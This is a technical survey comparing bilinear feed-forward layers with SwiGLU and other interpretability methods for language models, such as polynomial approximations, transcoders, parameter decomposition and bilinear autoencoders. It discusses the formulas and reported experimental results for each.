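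Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies, switching to each partway through training. Clipping SwiGLU's values at fixed limits only delayed the jumps. The loss stayed smooth with their own function, PowLU, which grows roughly in proportion to its input when the input is large. In a separate test of models with 124 billion parameters, the PowLU model scored higher than the SwiGLU model on 12 of 17 benchmarks, so limiting the growth doesn't seem to harm performance.

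A bilinear layer is probably more prone to extreme values than SwiGLU, because its units can produce them whether the gate is positive or negative. Neither clipping the product nor using PowLU suits a bilinear layer, because the layer would no longer be a polynomial and would lose its exact tensor description.

Constraining the weights would preserve that description. For an input x, a hidden unit with rows l and r has magnitude at most |l||r||x|². Most transformers normalise the input, which fixes |x|, so limiting the lengths of l and r limits the product. Loshchilov and Ginsburg keep weight vectors at length 1 throughout training. Because weights are constant after training, the same constraint would leave a bilinear layer bilinear, but they did not test it on a bilinear layer.

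Bilinear layers are polynomial, and *Polynomial Composition Activations* (2024) cites evidence that networks with purely polynomial activations tend to underperform. One of the functions it proposes rescales each power to keep it within a manageable range. The bilinear language models trained so far are evidence against a severe problem. Shazeer's had 24 blocks and came close to SwiGLU. But it also had softmax attention and normalisation, and none of the four comparisons reports training a bilinear model in FP8 or at the scale where Jiang and colleagues saw instability.

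### What model builders use

Gated layers with an activation function remain the usual choice in 2026. According to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), a later version of T5 uses GEGLU, the layer with the lowest loss in Shazeer's table. Jiang and colleagues trace the clipped form of SwiGLU to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 is an exception because it uses squared ReLU without a gate. None of these models uses bilinear layers.

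Developers have not published their reasons for not using bilinear layers, but the experiments suggest some. SwiGLU has the same number of weights as a bilinear layer, runs at almost the same speed in optimised code, and had a lower loss in both T5 experiments. It has also worked in models with hundreds of billions of parameters, whereas the largest bilinear model in these comparisons has about 500 million. A developer who switched to bilinear layers would accept a slightly higher loss and an unknown risk at scale in return for an interpretability benefit that nobody has yet demonstrated in a large model.

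A layer can be worth using even if its loss is slightly higher. NVIDIA chose squared ReLU for Nemotron-3, although Loshchilov and Ginsburg now recommend SwiGLU for their normalised models. Riggs doubts that anyone would deploy a polynomial model at the frontier if it scaled much worse, say by 50%. He sees a possible market in narrower systems where failures are expensive, such as self-driving cars, because a company might accept a less capable model if researchers could verify how it works. For general-purpose models, developers may find it cheaper to convert a trained SwiGLU model to bilinear layers than to train a new one. Pearce and colleagues tried this conversion on a model with 1.1 billion parameters.

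## Carrying the analysis over to SwiGLU and ReLU models

A SwiGLU layer has no exact bilinear tensor, but for some inputs it behaves almost like a bilinear layer. Researchers have used this similarity to retrain a SwiGLU model until it becomes bilinear, to approximate a layer with a quadratic, and to design a gate that keeps some properties of both kinds of layer. How well the analysis carries over depends largely on the gate inputs a trained model produces.

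### Where SwiGLU is close to bilinear

Swish multiplies its input z by the sigmoid σ(z), which is approximately ½ + z/4 when z is small. Therefore

Swish(z) ≈ z/2 + z²/4,

and a hidden unit with gate row l and value row r computes approximately

½(l·x)(r·x) + ¼(l·x)²(r·x).

When the gate input l·x is small, a SwiGLU unit's output is approximately ½(l·x)(r·x) + ¼(l·x)²(r·x), where l and r are the unit's two input weight vectors. The first term is half a bilinear unit. The second is a product of three inputs, which an interaction matrix can't represent. The second term is 5% as large as the first when l·x is 0.1, and half as large when l·x is 1.

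| Gate input z | Swish(z) | z/2 | z/2 + z²/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.07 | −2 | 2 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| −0.1 | −0.0475 | −0.05 | −0.0475 |
| 0.1 | 0.0525 | 0.05 | 0.0525 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 3.93 | 2 | 6 |

Both approximations fail when the gate input is large in magnitude. Swish(z) approaches z for large positive z and 0 for large negative z. A SwiGLU unit's output is therefore about half that of the corresponding bilinear unit when the gate input is near zero, about equal to it when the gate input is large and positive, and almost zero when the gate input is large and negative.

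Swish also has an exact formula, Swish(z) = z/2 + (z/2) tanh(z/2). *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* uses it to split a layer's output into a part that is the same for x and −x and a part that changes sign. Without biases, the part that stays the same is exactly ½D(Lx ⊙ Rx), half the output of a bilinear layer with the same weights. An eigendecomposition that ignores the gate describes this part exactly but omits the part that changes sign. The omitted part would cancel out if x and −x were equally common, but nothing in a language model guarantees that they are.

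### Converting TinyLlama

Pearce and colleagues removed the gate's nonlinearity by fine-tuning. They used a version of Swish with an adjustable parameter β:

Swish_β(z) = zσ(βz).

Ordinary SwiGLU has β = 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, so the gate outputs half its input, z/2, and the layer is bilinear. Lowering β is equivalent to shrinking the gate's inputs and enlarging its outputs by the same factor, which moves every unit toward the region where Swish is nearly linear.

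Setting β to 0 without retraining would do a lot of damage. Units with fully open gates would lose half their output, and units with closed gates would start to contribute. Pearce and colleagues therefore made the change gradually while fine-tuning TinyLlama-1.1B, which had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. Using web text from FineWeb, they lowered β from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens, then trained the resulting bilinear model on another 280 million. Because FineWeb differs from TinyLlama's original training data, they compared the result with a copy that received the same fine-tuning with β left at 1.

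The converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher, so the probability it gave the correct token was about 5% lower on average (geometric mean). That is roughly four times the final gap of 0.012 between Shazeer's bilinear and SwiGLU models, although the models and data differ too much for a close comparison. The converted model's gap was still narrowing when training stopped. The conversion took 400 million tokens, about 0.013% of the pretraining data, on a single GPU.

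Pearce and colleagues tried only this schedule and expect a better one to reduce the gap. Lowering β gradually may not matter much, however. In an earlier experiment with about 105 million tokens, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg reached the same loss whether they lowered β steadily or set it to 0 at the start.

They reported only the converted model's loss. They did not measure the rank of its interaction matrices, look for circuits or run benchmarks, so the experiment shows that conversion takes little compute but not that it makes a large model interpretable.

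The conversion may also change how the model works, even if its loss barely changes. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* reports that models trained with its MemGLU gate, which closes again at large positive inputs, reach nearly the same loss as SwiGLU models. But the two kinds of model use their gates differently, and suppressing large positive gate values in a trained SwiGLU model harms it. Similar losses are therefore weak evidence of similar computations. This matters to an auditor who wants to explain the original model, but not to a developer who deploys the converted one, because the explanation then applies to the model in use.

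### The best quadratic for a fixed layer

Belrose and Rigg leave the network unchanged and calculate the quadratic function that approximates it with the smallest average squared error. This average depends on the distribution of inputs, which they assume is Gaussian with a known mean and covariance. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with that mean and covariance, so using it adds the fewest assumptions about the data.

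To find the quadratic, one needs the average of the network's output multiplied by each input and by each pair of inputs. These averages run over hundreds of dimensions, but Stein's lemma reduces them to averages over one. For a standard normal variable x and a function g that doesn't grow too fast, the lemma states that

E[x g(x)] = E[g′(x)].

The standard normal density p satisfies p′(x) = −x p(x), so the integral of x g(x) p(x) equals minus the integral of g(x) p′(x). Integrating by parts turns this into the integral of g′(x) p(x), which proves the lemma. For jointly Gaussian variables X and Y, where Y has mean zero, the lemma becomes E[g(X)Y] = Cov(X, Y) E[g′(X)]. This gives the linear coefficients when X is the input to a hidden unit and Y is one of the network's inputs.

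The quadratic coefficients require averages of the form E[g(X)Y₁Y₂]. One can split each Y into the part that X predicts and a remainder:

Y₁ = α₁ + γ₁X + ε₁ and Y₂ = α₂ + γ₂X + ε₂.

Because the variables are jointly Gaussian, the remainders are independent of X, and they average zero. Multiplying out therefore leaves

E[g(X)Y₁Y₂] = γ₁γ₂ E[g(X)X²] + (α₁γ₂ + α₂γ₁) E[g(X)X] + (α₁α₂ + Cov(ε₁, ε₂)) E[g(X)].

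Belrose and Rigg's printed version multiplies α₁α₂ by the covariance in the last term, where it should add them. If g = 1 and X is unrelated to the other two variables, the left side is E[Y₁Y₂], which equals the product of the means plus the covariance. Their general theorem gives the correct sum.

### ReLU as a quadratic

A single ReLU with a standard normal input shows how good the approximation can be. It helps to write the quadratic as

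c₀ + c₁x + c₂(x² − 1),

because 1, x and x² − 1 are uncorrelated under the standard normal distribution, so one can find each coefficient separately.

The constant c₀ is the average of ReLU(x), which is 1/√(2π), or 0.399. By Stein's lemma, c₁ is the average slope of ReLU, which is ½ because the slope is 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise. For c₂, apply the lemma to x ReLU(x), whose derivative is 2ReLU(x). This gives E[x² ReLU(x)] = 0.798. Subtracting E[ReLU(x)] leaves 0.399, and dividing by 2, the variance of x² − 1, gives 0.199. The best quadratic is therefore

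0.199 + 0.5x + 0.199x².

The variance of ReLU(x) is ½ − 1/(2π), or 0.341. The linear term accounts for 0.25 of this (73%) and the quadratic term for another 0.080, so together they explain 96.7% of the variance.

The fit is good on average because most inputs are small. At x = −3 the quadratic gives 0.49 instead of 0, and at x = −5 it gives 2.7. An input of −5 almost never occurs under the assumed distribution, so this error barely affects the 96.7% figure, but in a real network the rare large inputs may be the interesting ones.

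For a ReLU layer with standard normal inputs, weight rows l of norm 1 and no biases, each hidden unit adds 0.199(l·x)² to the quadratic part. The interaction matrix for an output direction is a weighted sum of the matrices l lᵀ, and one can decompose it into eigenvectors as in a bilinear layer.

### Gated units are harder to approximate

The same method works for gated layers because the gate input and the value input are also jointly Gaussian. But a quadratic fits a single gated unit less well than it fits a ReLU.

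We can start by treating the gate input z and the value input w as independent standard normal variables. Independence is a reasonable starting assumption because Gerstner and Schütze found that the gate and value rows of most neurons in 12 open models are close to perpendicular. The best quadratic approximation is then (0.207 + 0.5z)w for a SwiGLU unit and (0.399 + 0.5z)w for a ReGLU unit. The bilinear term, 0.5zw, explains 70% of the variance for SwiGLU and 50% for ReGLU. Adding the linear term raises both figures to 82%.

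The bilinear term is the same for both gates because each gate function is z/2 plus an even function of z. Decomposing a SwiGLU layer as if its gate were linear therefore gives the right interaction matrix, up to a factor of ½, but omits a linear term that accounts for 12% of the variance in this calculation.

The remaining error comes from the gates opening and closing. Queiruga showed that a ReGLU layer is piecewise quadratic. A single quadratic has to cover all the pieces, so it gives every unit half its open-gate strength, whether its gate is open or closed.

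These figures are for individual units. In a layer with thousands of units, the errors could partly cancel or add up, and nobody seems to have measured which happens in a trained language model.

### Tests on digits

Belrose and Rigg's quadratic for MNIST, which explained over 95% of the variance, approximates a ReLU network with one hidden layer at the end of training. They modelled the images as a mixture of ten Gaussians, one per digit. This suits MNIST well because people find it hard to distinguish real digits from samples of such a mixture.

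They also fitted polynomials to saved checkpoints. Between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, the share of variance left unexplained rose sharply for the linear fit but stayed nearly constant for the quadratic fit, so most of the complexity the network gained in this period was quadratic. The leading eigenvectors looked most like digits between about 4,000 and 16,000 steps and later picked up stray pixels as the network began to overfit.

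To test whether the approximation captured something the network used, they built an attack from the linear fit. A singular value decomposition of the fit's coefficients gives ten directions in pixel space, and they removed these from every test image, starting with the most important. The ReLU network's accuracy fell at almost exactly the same rate as the approximations' accuracy. It was below 50% with four directions removed and close to chance with all ten removed, although people could still recognise the digits.

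This is good evidence that the linear fit found directions the network depends on, including on altered images. It provides little evidence about the quadratic eigenvectors, because the attack did not use them.

Despite the paper's title, the quadratic for MNIST comes only partly from a closed formula. Belrose and Rigg calculated the coefficients for standard normal inputs and then refined them by gradient descent on samples from a mixture of Gaussians. The exact solution for the mixture requires a matrix of about 95 billion numbers, because 784 pixels give 307,720 distinct products of two pixels. A single Gaussian would be easier, because a change of coordinates turns it into a standard normal.

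Scaling up to language models would be difficult. For a feed-forward layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the quadratic has about 34 billion distinct coefficients. The formulas cover networks with one hidden layer, so they could describe each feed-forward layer of a transformer separately but not the whole model. Belrose and Rigg suggest applying them layer by layer but did not try it. When inputs are far from Gaussian, they recommend refining the quadratic on real samples, which would make the explanation depend on a dataset again.

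### A gate that stays close to linear

Instead of approximating an existing gate, Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, designed a new one. They wanted a layer that performs as well as SwiGLU but whose weights one can still analyse like those of a bilinear layer. Their gate, Signed Quadratic Shrink (SQS), is

SQS(z) = (z − c sgn(z))/(1 + λ|z|),

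where sgn(z) is 1 if z is zero or positive and −1 if it is negative. They set λ to 0.5 and c to 0.01. (The general formula has a third parameter, p, which they set to 1 to save computation.) The denominator compresses large inputs: 1 becomes 0.66, 4 becomes 1.33, and no output exceeds 2 in size.

Unlike Swish units, SQS units never switch off, because they give the same output for x and −x, as bilinear units do. For large inputs, an SQS unit's output grows only in proportion to the input, while a bilinear unit's output grows with the square. This slower growth might help with the extreme values that cause problems in SwiGLU models during low-precision training, although Abohwo and Mosen did not test this.

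They trained a four-layer transformer on TinyStories with each of five gates.

| Gate | Final loss |
|---|---|
| SQS | 1.9020 |
| ReLU | 1.9021 |
| SwiGLU | 1.9042 |
| GELU | 1.9061 |
| Bilinear | 1.9065 |

SQS has the lowest loss, but the losses span only 0.0045, and the ReLU gate does almost as well. The model is also tiny, with 128 dimensions. Abohwo and Mosen averaged their image results over five runs but do not mention repeated runs for TinyStories, so these differences in loss could easily be noise. SQS's advantage over bilinear layers is clearer on Fashion-MNIST, where SQS reached 86.2% accuracy, bilinear 84.6% and SwiGLU 86.8%.

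To examine the weights, they decomposed one-layer image classifiers as Pearce and colleagues had done. The leading eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear classifier, and the others they compared had a similarity of at least 0.5. Pearce and colleagues had found similarities of only 0.8 to 0.9 between bilinear classifiers trained from different random weights. The SQS figure may be higher because the training settings differed, such as the amount of noise added to the images.

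The similarity shows that the two networks learned similar weights, but not that the eigenvectors explain the SQS network's outputs, because the decomposition leaves out the gate. An SQS layer divides each hidden unit by 1 + λ|l·x|, which depends on all the inputs to its gate, so the eigenvectors no longer contribute independently as they do in a bilinear layer.

The error is probably modest for small gate inputs. If z and w are again independent standard normals, a bilinear term explains about 97% of the variance of an SQS unit, compared with 70% for SwiGLU. As the gate inputs grow, the share falls towards 64%, because SQS then preserves little more than the sign of z. Abohwo and Mosen could have measured the error by checking a trained network's accuracy after removing the gate or keeping only a few eigenvectors, but they report neither test.

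### What gated neurons do in trained models

Studies of individual neurons give some idea of what treating an ordinary SwiGLU model as bilinear would get right. Gerstner and Schütze sorted neurons by the angles between their gate, value and output weights. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons, and up to half in the early-middle layers, write to a direction similar to one they read. Most of these amplify the input's component along the value direction when the gate is open.

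Many neurons also do what Gerstner and Schütze call double checking, where the gate and value rows are nearly perpendicular but represent the same concept. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the direction (1, 1). A neuron with these rows has a strongly positive activation only if the input matches both, which makes it more selective than a neuron with a single row.

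The eigenvectors describe half of this behaviour well. The unit's positive eigenvector is (1, 1)/√2, which is the shared concept. But SwiGLU's switch also brings a unit's output close to zero when its gate input is strongly negative. Without the switch, the unit would respond as strongly when both checks fail as when both pass.

Weakly negative gate inputs can still affect a neuron's output. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) collects separate text examples for each combination of signs of a neuron's two inputs. One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B writes the direction for "again", while both of its input rows point away from "again". Its activations are most interpretable when both inputs are negative, which happens 17% of the time, often after words such as "once". Swish then turns the gate input into a small negative number, and multiplying it by the other negative input gives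 a positive product, so the neuron strengthens the prediction of "again".

A researcher who treated Swish as a ReLU would miss this, because a ReLU would output zero. A bilinear reading gets the sign right, but it does not distinguish these cases from those in which both inputs are positive, where Gerstner and Schütze found no pattern.

This is a single neuron, chosen because it seemed likely to be interpretable, but Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, found that negative gate inputs matter more widely. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, they picked the neurons whose gate inputs on real text were furthest from a Gaussian distribution, and set only the negative gate inputs of those neurons to zero. Doing this to 2% of the neurons in each layer doubled the perplexity (e raised to the loss) of Llama and Mistral, and doing it to 5% doubled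 Qwen's.

Changing strongly non-Gaussian neurons sharply reduced accuracy on tests of grammar, even when they made up only 1% of each layer. Kong and colleagues had to change between 20% and 50% of each layer to raise perplexity by the same amount using the neurons closest to Gaussian, and this left grammar accuracy largely intact. In Llama, however, changing these neurons raised the average error on other tests by about 11 percentage points, compared with 4 for the strongly non-Gaussian neurons.

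Swish is never lower than −0.28, so small outputs are evidently important in these models. The result is also a reason to be cautious about Gaussian approximations, because the neurons whose gate inputs are least Gaussian are among those whose removal harms the models most. A quadratic that is accurate on average could still be inaccurate for these neurons.

A neuron's gate row can also mix several concepts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits the gate row of one Gemma-2-2B neuron into parts that respond to time expressions, negation and code for graphical interfaces. For the parts it tested in detail, sentences written to match a part's description activated the neuron more strongly than neutral sentences did. In an interaction matrix, each of these concepts would combine with everything in the value row, so removing the gate's nonlinearity would not by itself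 separate them.

The bilinear analysis has worked on at least one unconverted model. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) studies massive activations, the extreme values that a few tokens develop in a few dimensions of the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B, a feed-forward layer near the start creates them and one near the end cancels them. For the affected tokens, Swish barely changes the size or direction of the gate inputs, so these layers are nearly bilinear.

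Sun and colleagues therefore computed a symmetric interaction matrix for each output dimension. In the dimensions with massive activations, one eigenvalue λ is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and the eigenvector s that belongs to it is nearly the same in all of them. Normalisation fixes the length of the layer's input at √d, where d is its number of dimensions, so the output is approximately

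λ(s·x)² = λd cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between x and s. This explains why the extreme values appear together and in nearly fixed proportions: whenever an input lines up with s, it triggers every affected dimension at once, and the eigenvalues set the proportions. Ordinary dimensions have no such dominant eigenvalue.

*Which the Eye Fears* (2026) repeats the analysis on a model with 1.28 billion parameters. Typically, about 3% of the leading eigenvector's squared length lies in the dimensions with massive activations. This is six times the share expected for a random direction, but it means the layer detects the affected tokens mainly from the other dimensions.

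The quadratic formula predicts the same output for −s as for s, but it holds only for inputs along s. Sun and colleagues found that the gate and value rows of the most important units are nearly parallel, so an input along −s would close the gates that an input along s opens, and the layer would produce almost none of the predicted spike.

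## Explaining ordinary models without changing their layers

Converting a deployed SwiGLU model to bilinear layers leaves an auditor with a different model to explain, and the developer would have to retest it. Bilinear layers are therefore worth the trouble only if they give better explanations than methods that leave the model unchanged. One such method is Belrose and Rigg's polynomial approximation. Others are transcoders, parameter decomposition and bilinear autoencoders, all of which researchers have applied to language models.

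### Replacing a layer with a sparse stand-in

A transcoder imitates a feed-forward layer with a much wider one that uses only a few hidden units at a time. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, used the form

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where TopK keeps only the k largest values. Each hidden unit is a feature. Its row of W₁ is the direction it detects, and its column of W₂ is what it adds to the output.

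For any one input, only k features are active, so the transcoder acts as a matrix of rank at most k. The layer usually acts as a matrix of much higher rank. Paulo and colleagues therefore added a term W_skip x, which can capture any nearly linear part of the layer's behaviour, and called the result a skip transcoder.

To score a feature, they showed Llama 3.1 70B examples of text that activates it and had the model write a description. They then tested whether the description was enough to pick out other texts that activate the feature (detection) or the right words within them (fuzzing). These are the results for Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features of which 32 are active at a time. The SAE was trained on the feed-forward layer's output.

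| Method | Fuzzing | Detection | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 74.6% | 70.2% | 1.10% |
| Transcoder | 85.4% | 78.7% | 1.23% |
| Skip transcoder | 86.4% | 80.9% | 0.73% |

Transcoder features were clearly easier to describe than SAE features, but only the skip transcoder also degraded the model less than the SAE when its output replaced the real one. The pattern held in models up to Gemma 2 2B, the largest in the study. However, the skip term adds a dense matrix, W_skip, that needs its own explanation, which Paulo and colleagues left for later work.

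Training the transcoders took 8 billion tokens of text per model, and the models stayed frozen. Other groups have since built larger transcoders, such as those for Qwen-3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which have 163,840 features per layer.

Researchers can use transcoders to trace a prediction back through a model. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small has to continue with a number above 37. Dunefsky and colleagues traced this behaviour to features in feed-forward layer 10, which earlier features activate through a single attention head in layer 9. Researchers who had studied the same behaviour neuron by neuron had also found layer 10 important.

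### How much of a transcoder belongs to the model

A stand-in can predict a layer's output well and still compute it differently. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for this problem in 13 open transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They found that many features were near-copies of single neurons. In the late layers of Gemma 3, these near-copies accounted for 58% of all feature activations in the 1-billion-parameter model and 83% in the largest.

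The neuron copies also accounted for most of the transcoder's faithfulness to the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the layer, the matrices that describe how small changes in the input change the output. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. The neuron copies alone gave the same similarity, and all the other features together gave about 0.05. When they trained two transcoders with a million features each, only about 22,000 features recurred in both, and about half of those were neuron copies.

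For a gated neuron with gate row l and value row r, Shabalin and Piotrowski use l + r as the direction that drives positive outputs and r − l as the direction that drives negative ones. If l and r have the same length, these are the eigenvectors of the corresponding bilinear unit, up to sign. A transcoder feature that copies a neuron has therefore learned, from a large amount of text, a direction that could be computed from two rows of weights.

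Transcoders do detect some patterns that individual neurons miss. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for detectors of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself in 76% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. It is less clear whether the model uses these features. Keeping only a layer's most active neurons and adding a learned linear map after them matched the model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though it reconstructed the layer's output less accurately.

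### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition splits the model's own weights into parts instead of using a stand-in layer. The parts are chosen so that the model needs only a few of them for any one input. Braun and colleagues introduced the first version in early 2025, but each part was as large as the whole model. A second version later that year used smaller parts and was tested mainly on toy networks. In 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun, Sharkey and colleagues, extended the method to a small language model.

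The method writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ,

where Δ is a small remainder. Each part u_c v_cᵀ reads the input along one direction, v_c, and writes along another, u_c. A singular value decomposition also has this form, but its directions are perpendicular, and there are never more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. Here the directions can overlap and there can be more of them, which suits features in superposition.

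A second network predicts how important each part is at each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. During training, the part's actual strength is

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A part with g = 1 always stays at full strength, while a part with g = 0 can have any strength at all. Training pushes the importances down while keeping the model's predictions nearly unchanged. Some values of r are random. An optimiser picks others to do as much damage as possible.

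Deleting all the unimportant parts at once and checking that the predictions stay the same is a simpler test, but too easy to pass. One could invent a separate matrix for each training text that reproduces the right output for that text, and mark only that matrix as important for that text. The result would be a lookup table that contains no information about how the model works. The stricter test rules this out because turning on several of these matrices together would ruin the output.

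The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed up to 38,912 parts across its 24 weight matrices, and about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, 205 parts were important at each token, about 2% of those in use.

| Version of the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 |
| Each part at a random strength between its importance and 1 | 2.84 |
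| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 |

The gap in the last row, the one that matters for a short explanation, is large. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The optimiser could also find harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant parts. The KL divergence, which measures how far the predictions have moved, was 0.8 after 20 steps of searching. After 320 steps it was 40, and the predictions bore little relation to the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think full robustness is the right goal, because an optimiser can select only the traces of interference that push in the same direction. They say they don't know how much robustness is enough.

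Many of the parts are easy to interpret, including in attention layers. For example, one part of a key matrix responds to "it" and one part of a query matrix responds to forms of "to be", so together they detect phrases such as "it is". Another pair directs attention to recent tokens in several heads at once, so analyzing one head at a time would have split up that behaviour.

Parameter decomposition also seems less prone than transcoders to producing spurious narrow features. When Bushnaq and colleagues raised the maximum number of parts from half to four times that of the main run, the number in use, as counted for this test, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. Parameter decomposition also had a lower loss than transcoders for a given number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when both methods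 were trained on the same objective.

As a practical test, researchers edited one part of the model by hand so that it would complete emoticons with an "o". This worked, but fine-tuning a small add-on to the weights with 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects.

The decomposition took about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model. The published dimensions of the network that predicts the importances imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. That may be acceptable for a model with 67 million parameters, but it would be a serious obstacle for one with billions.

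### Fitting quadratics to an ordinary model's activations

A bilinear autoencoder keeps the product of two projections but moves it out of the model and into the tool. Each of its features is a quadratic function of the activation vector x:

z_i = xᵀW_i x.

The autoencoder reconstructs the matrix xxᵀ, which contains every product of two entries of x, as the sum of the matrices W_i weighted by z_i. For a model with 1,024 dimensions, xxᵀ has about a million entries, but training never has to build it. The squared error expands to

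Σ_i Σ_j z_i z_j ⟨W_i, W_j⟩ − 2 Σ_i z_i² + |x|⁴,

where ⟨W_i, W_j⟩ is the inner product of two matrices, which comes directly from the autoencoder's weights.

The eigendecomposition of W_i shows which shapes a feature can detect. If W_i has a single non-zero eigenvalue, the feature is strong beyond either of two parallel planes. If it has two equal positive eigenvalues, the feature is constant around a circle in the plane of the two eigenvectors. If the two eigenvalues have opposite signs, the feature is constant along hyperbolas. An SAE feature can only detect one side of a flat boundary, so an SAE needs several features to cover a circle.

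*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (October 2025) shows the first digits of years arranged in a circle and different senses of "new" in a triangle, both off-centre. Two other examples, verb negation and conjunctions such as "because", look linear. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (May 2026) concentrates on Qwen3.5-0.8B and repeats the reconstruction tests on Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B. In one Qwen feature, occurrences of "drug" lie between coffee, smoking and alcohol. In another, the "de" of names such as Catherine de Medici lies between the English "of" and unrelated uses of "de".

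The researchers picked these examples by hand, and most of the structures are not very curved. Of six features they chose by position in the dictionary, they describe two as mainly linear and four as clusters. The weights determine the subspace and the surfaces on which a feature is constant, but researchers have to project real activations into that subspace to see, for example, that the years form a circle.

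The May paper also bears on whether low rank is a natural property of language models. In one version of the autoencoder, each feature could combine only a few squared projections, about 16 on average, and five dimensions captured most features well. Without this restriction, reconstruction improved but nearly all the features had high rank, so the low rank in the first version was a result of the restriction.

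Individual features agreed by just 15% to 50% between autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training encouraged sparsity, while the overall subspace agreed by more than 90% when the sparsity settings were similar. The researchers have not yet tested whether removing a feature changes the model's behaviour, so the circle of years might be visible in the activations without the model using it.

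### How bilinear layers compare

| Method | Exactness | Data | Retraining the model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | approximates each layer | 0.5 to 8 billion tokens | none | 27B parameters |
| Parameter decomposition | parts and remainder add up to the weights, but a short list of parts is approximate | 13 billion tokens | none | 67M |
| Bilinear autoencoder | approximates the activations | 8 million tokens | none | about 1B |
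| Bilinear layer | exact for the layer | none for interactions, but SAE features need data | from scratch, or 400 million tokens to convert | 335M analysed, 1.1B converted |

Bilinear layers have the best claim to exactness, but only for the complete tensor. A short explanation has to drop terms, and in the negation circuit the two leading eigenvectors left about half of the variance unexplained. The main advantage over a transcoder is that the dropped terms are known, whereas a transcoder's error can only be measured on the inputs tested.

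Analyzing deep bilinear models also depends on data, because it requires SAEs. But only the features come from data, whereas the other methods learn both their pieces and how those pieces behave from data.

The compute needed for retraining is a weaker objection to conversion than one might expect. Converting TinyLlama took 400 million tokens, fewer than the 500 million that Bushnaq and colleagues used for the transcoders in their comparison. But each token takes more compute in a conversion, because training updates the whole model, and the SAEs also have to be trained.

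Researchers have applied transcoders to models with tens of billions of parameters, far larger than any they have studied with the other methods, although a Jacobian similarity of 0.3 suggests that transcoders trade faithfulness for scale. Bilinear autoencoders need by far the least compute, training in about 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card, but they describe what a model represents rather than what a layer computes.

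### Test beds and narrow systems

Bilinear models can be useful to researchers even if frontier developers don't adopt them. One argument from researchers who favour them is that they make good test beds, because if an explanation fails in a bilinear model, an elementwise nonlinearity cannot be the cause.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model built so that its feed-forward layers add up a few known vectors. This makes it possible to check whether a method finds those vectors, which can't be done on an ordinary model. The vectors that a transcoder recovered were on average 53% more similar to the true ones than those from an SAE.

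Researchers could also test a transcoder on a bilinear model, whose interactions are known exactly, to see whether it captures them correctly for every input. But the model has no known list of true features, since the same tensor can be split up in many ways. A test network can also mislead researchers if it contains an unintended shortcut, as Bhagat and colleagues found in a toy network that Braun and colleagues had built to test parameter decomposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built a corrected version, partly to provide a test with a known solution.

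Some of these methods should also work better on a bilinear model. Parameter decomposition identifies which weights a model needs for an input, but not what the GELU does when several parts feed the same neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues say that their graphs of influence between parts therefore fall short of a full account of the computation. In a bilinear layer, suppose that L splits into parts u_c v_cᵀ and R into parts s_k t_kᵀ. Leaving out the remainders, the hidden values are

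Lx ⊙ Rx = Σ_c Σ_k (v_c·x)(t_k·x)(u_c ⊙ s_k),

so the weights give the joint effect of every pair of parts. Bilinear autoencoders would benefit too. If xxᵀ is approximately Σ_i z_i W_i, then a layer's output along any direction, with interaction matrix Q, is approximately

Σ_i z_i ⟨Q, W_i⟩.

Each feature then has a fixed effect on each output, whereas with SAE features one has to add up pairs. But researchers have so far tested both methods only on ordinary models.

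The other argument concerns narrow systems, where a company might give up some accuracy for a model that engineers can check. Besides self-driving cars, examples include power grids and banking. A company that trains such a system can choose its architecture, so it doesn't matter that SwiGLU is widely used elsewhere. Biology is another candidate, because researchers may want the explanation itself. A model that predicts gene activity would be more useful if they could read from it which genes regulate which.

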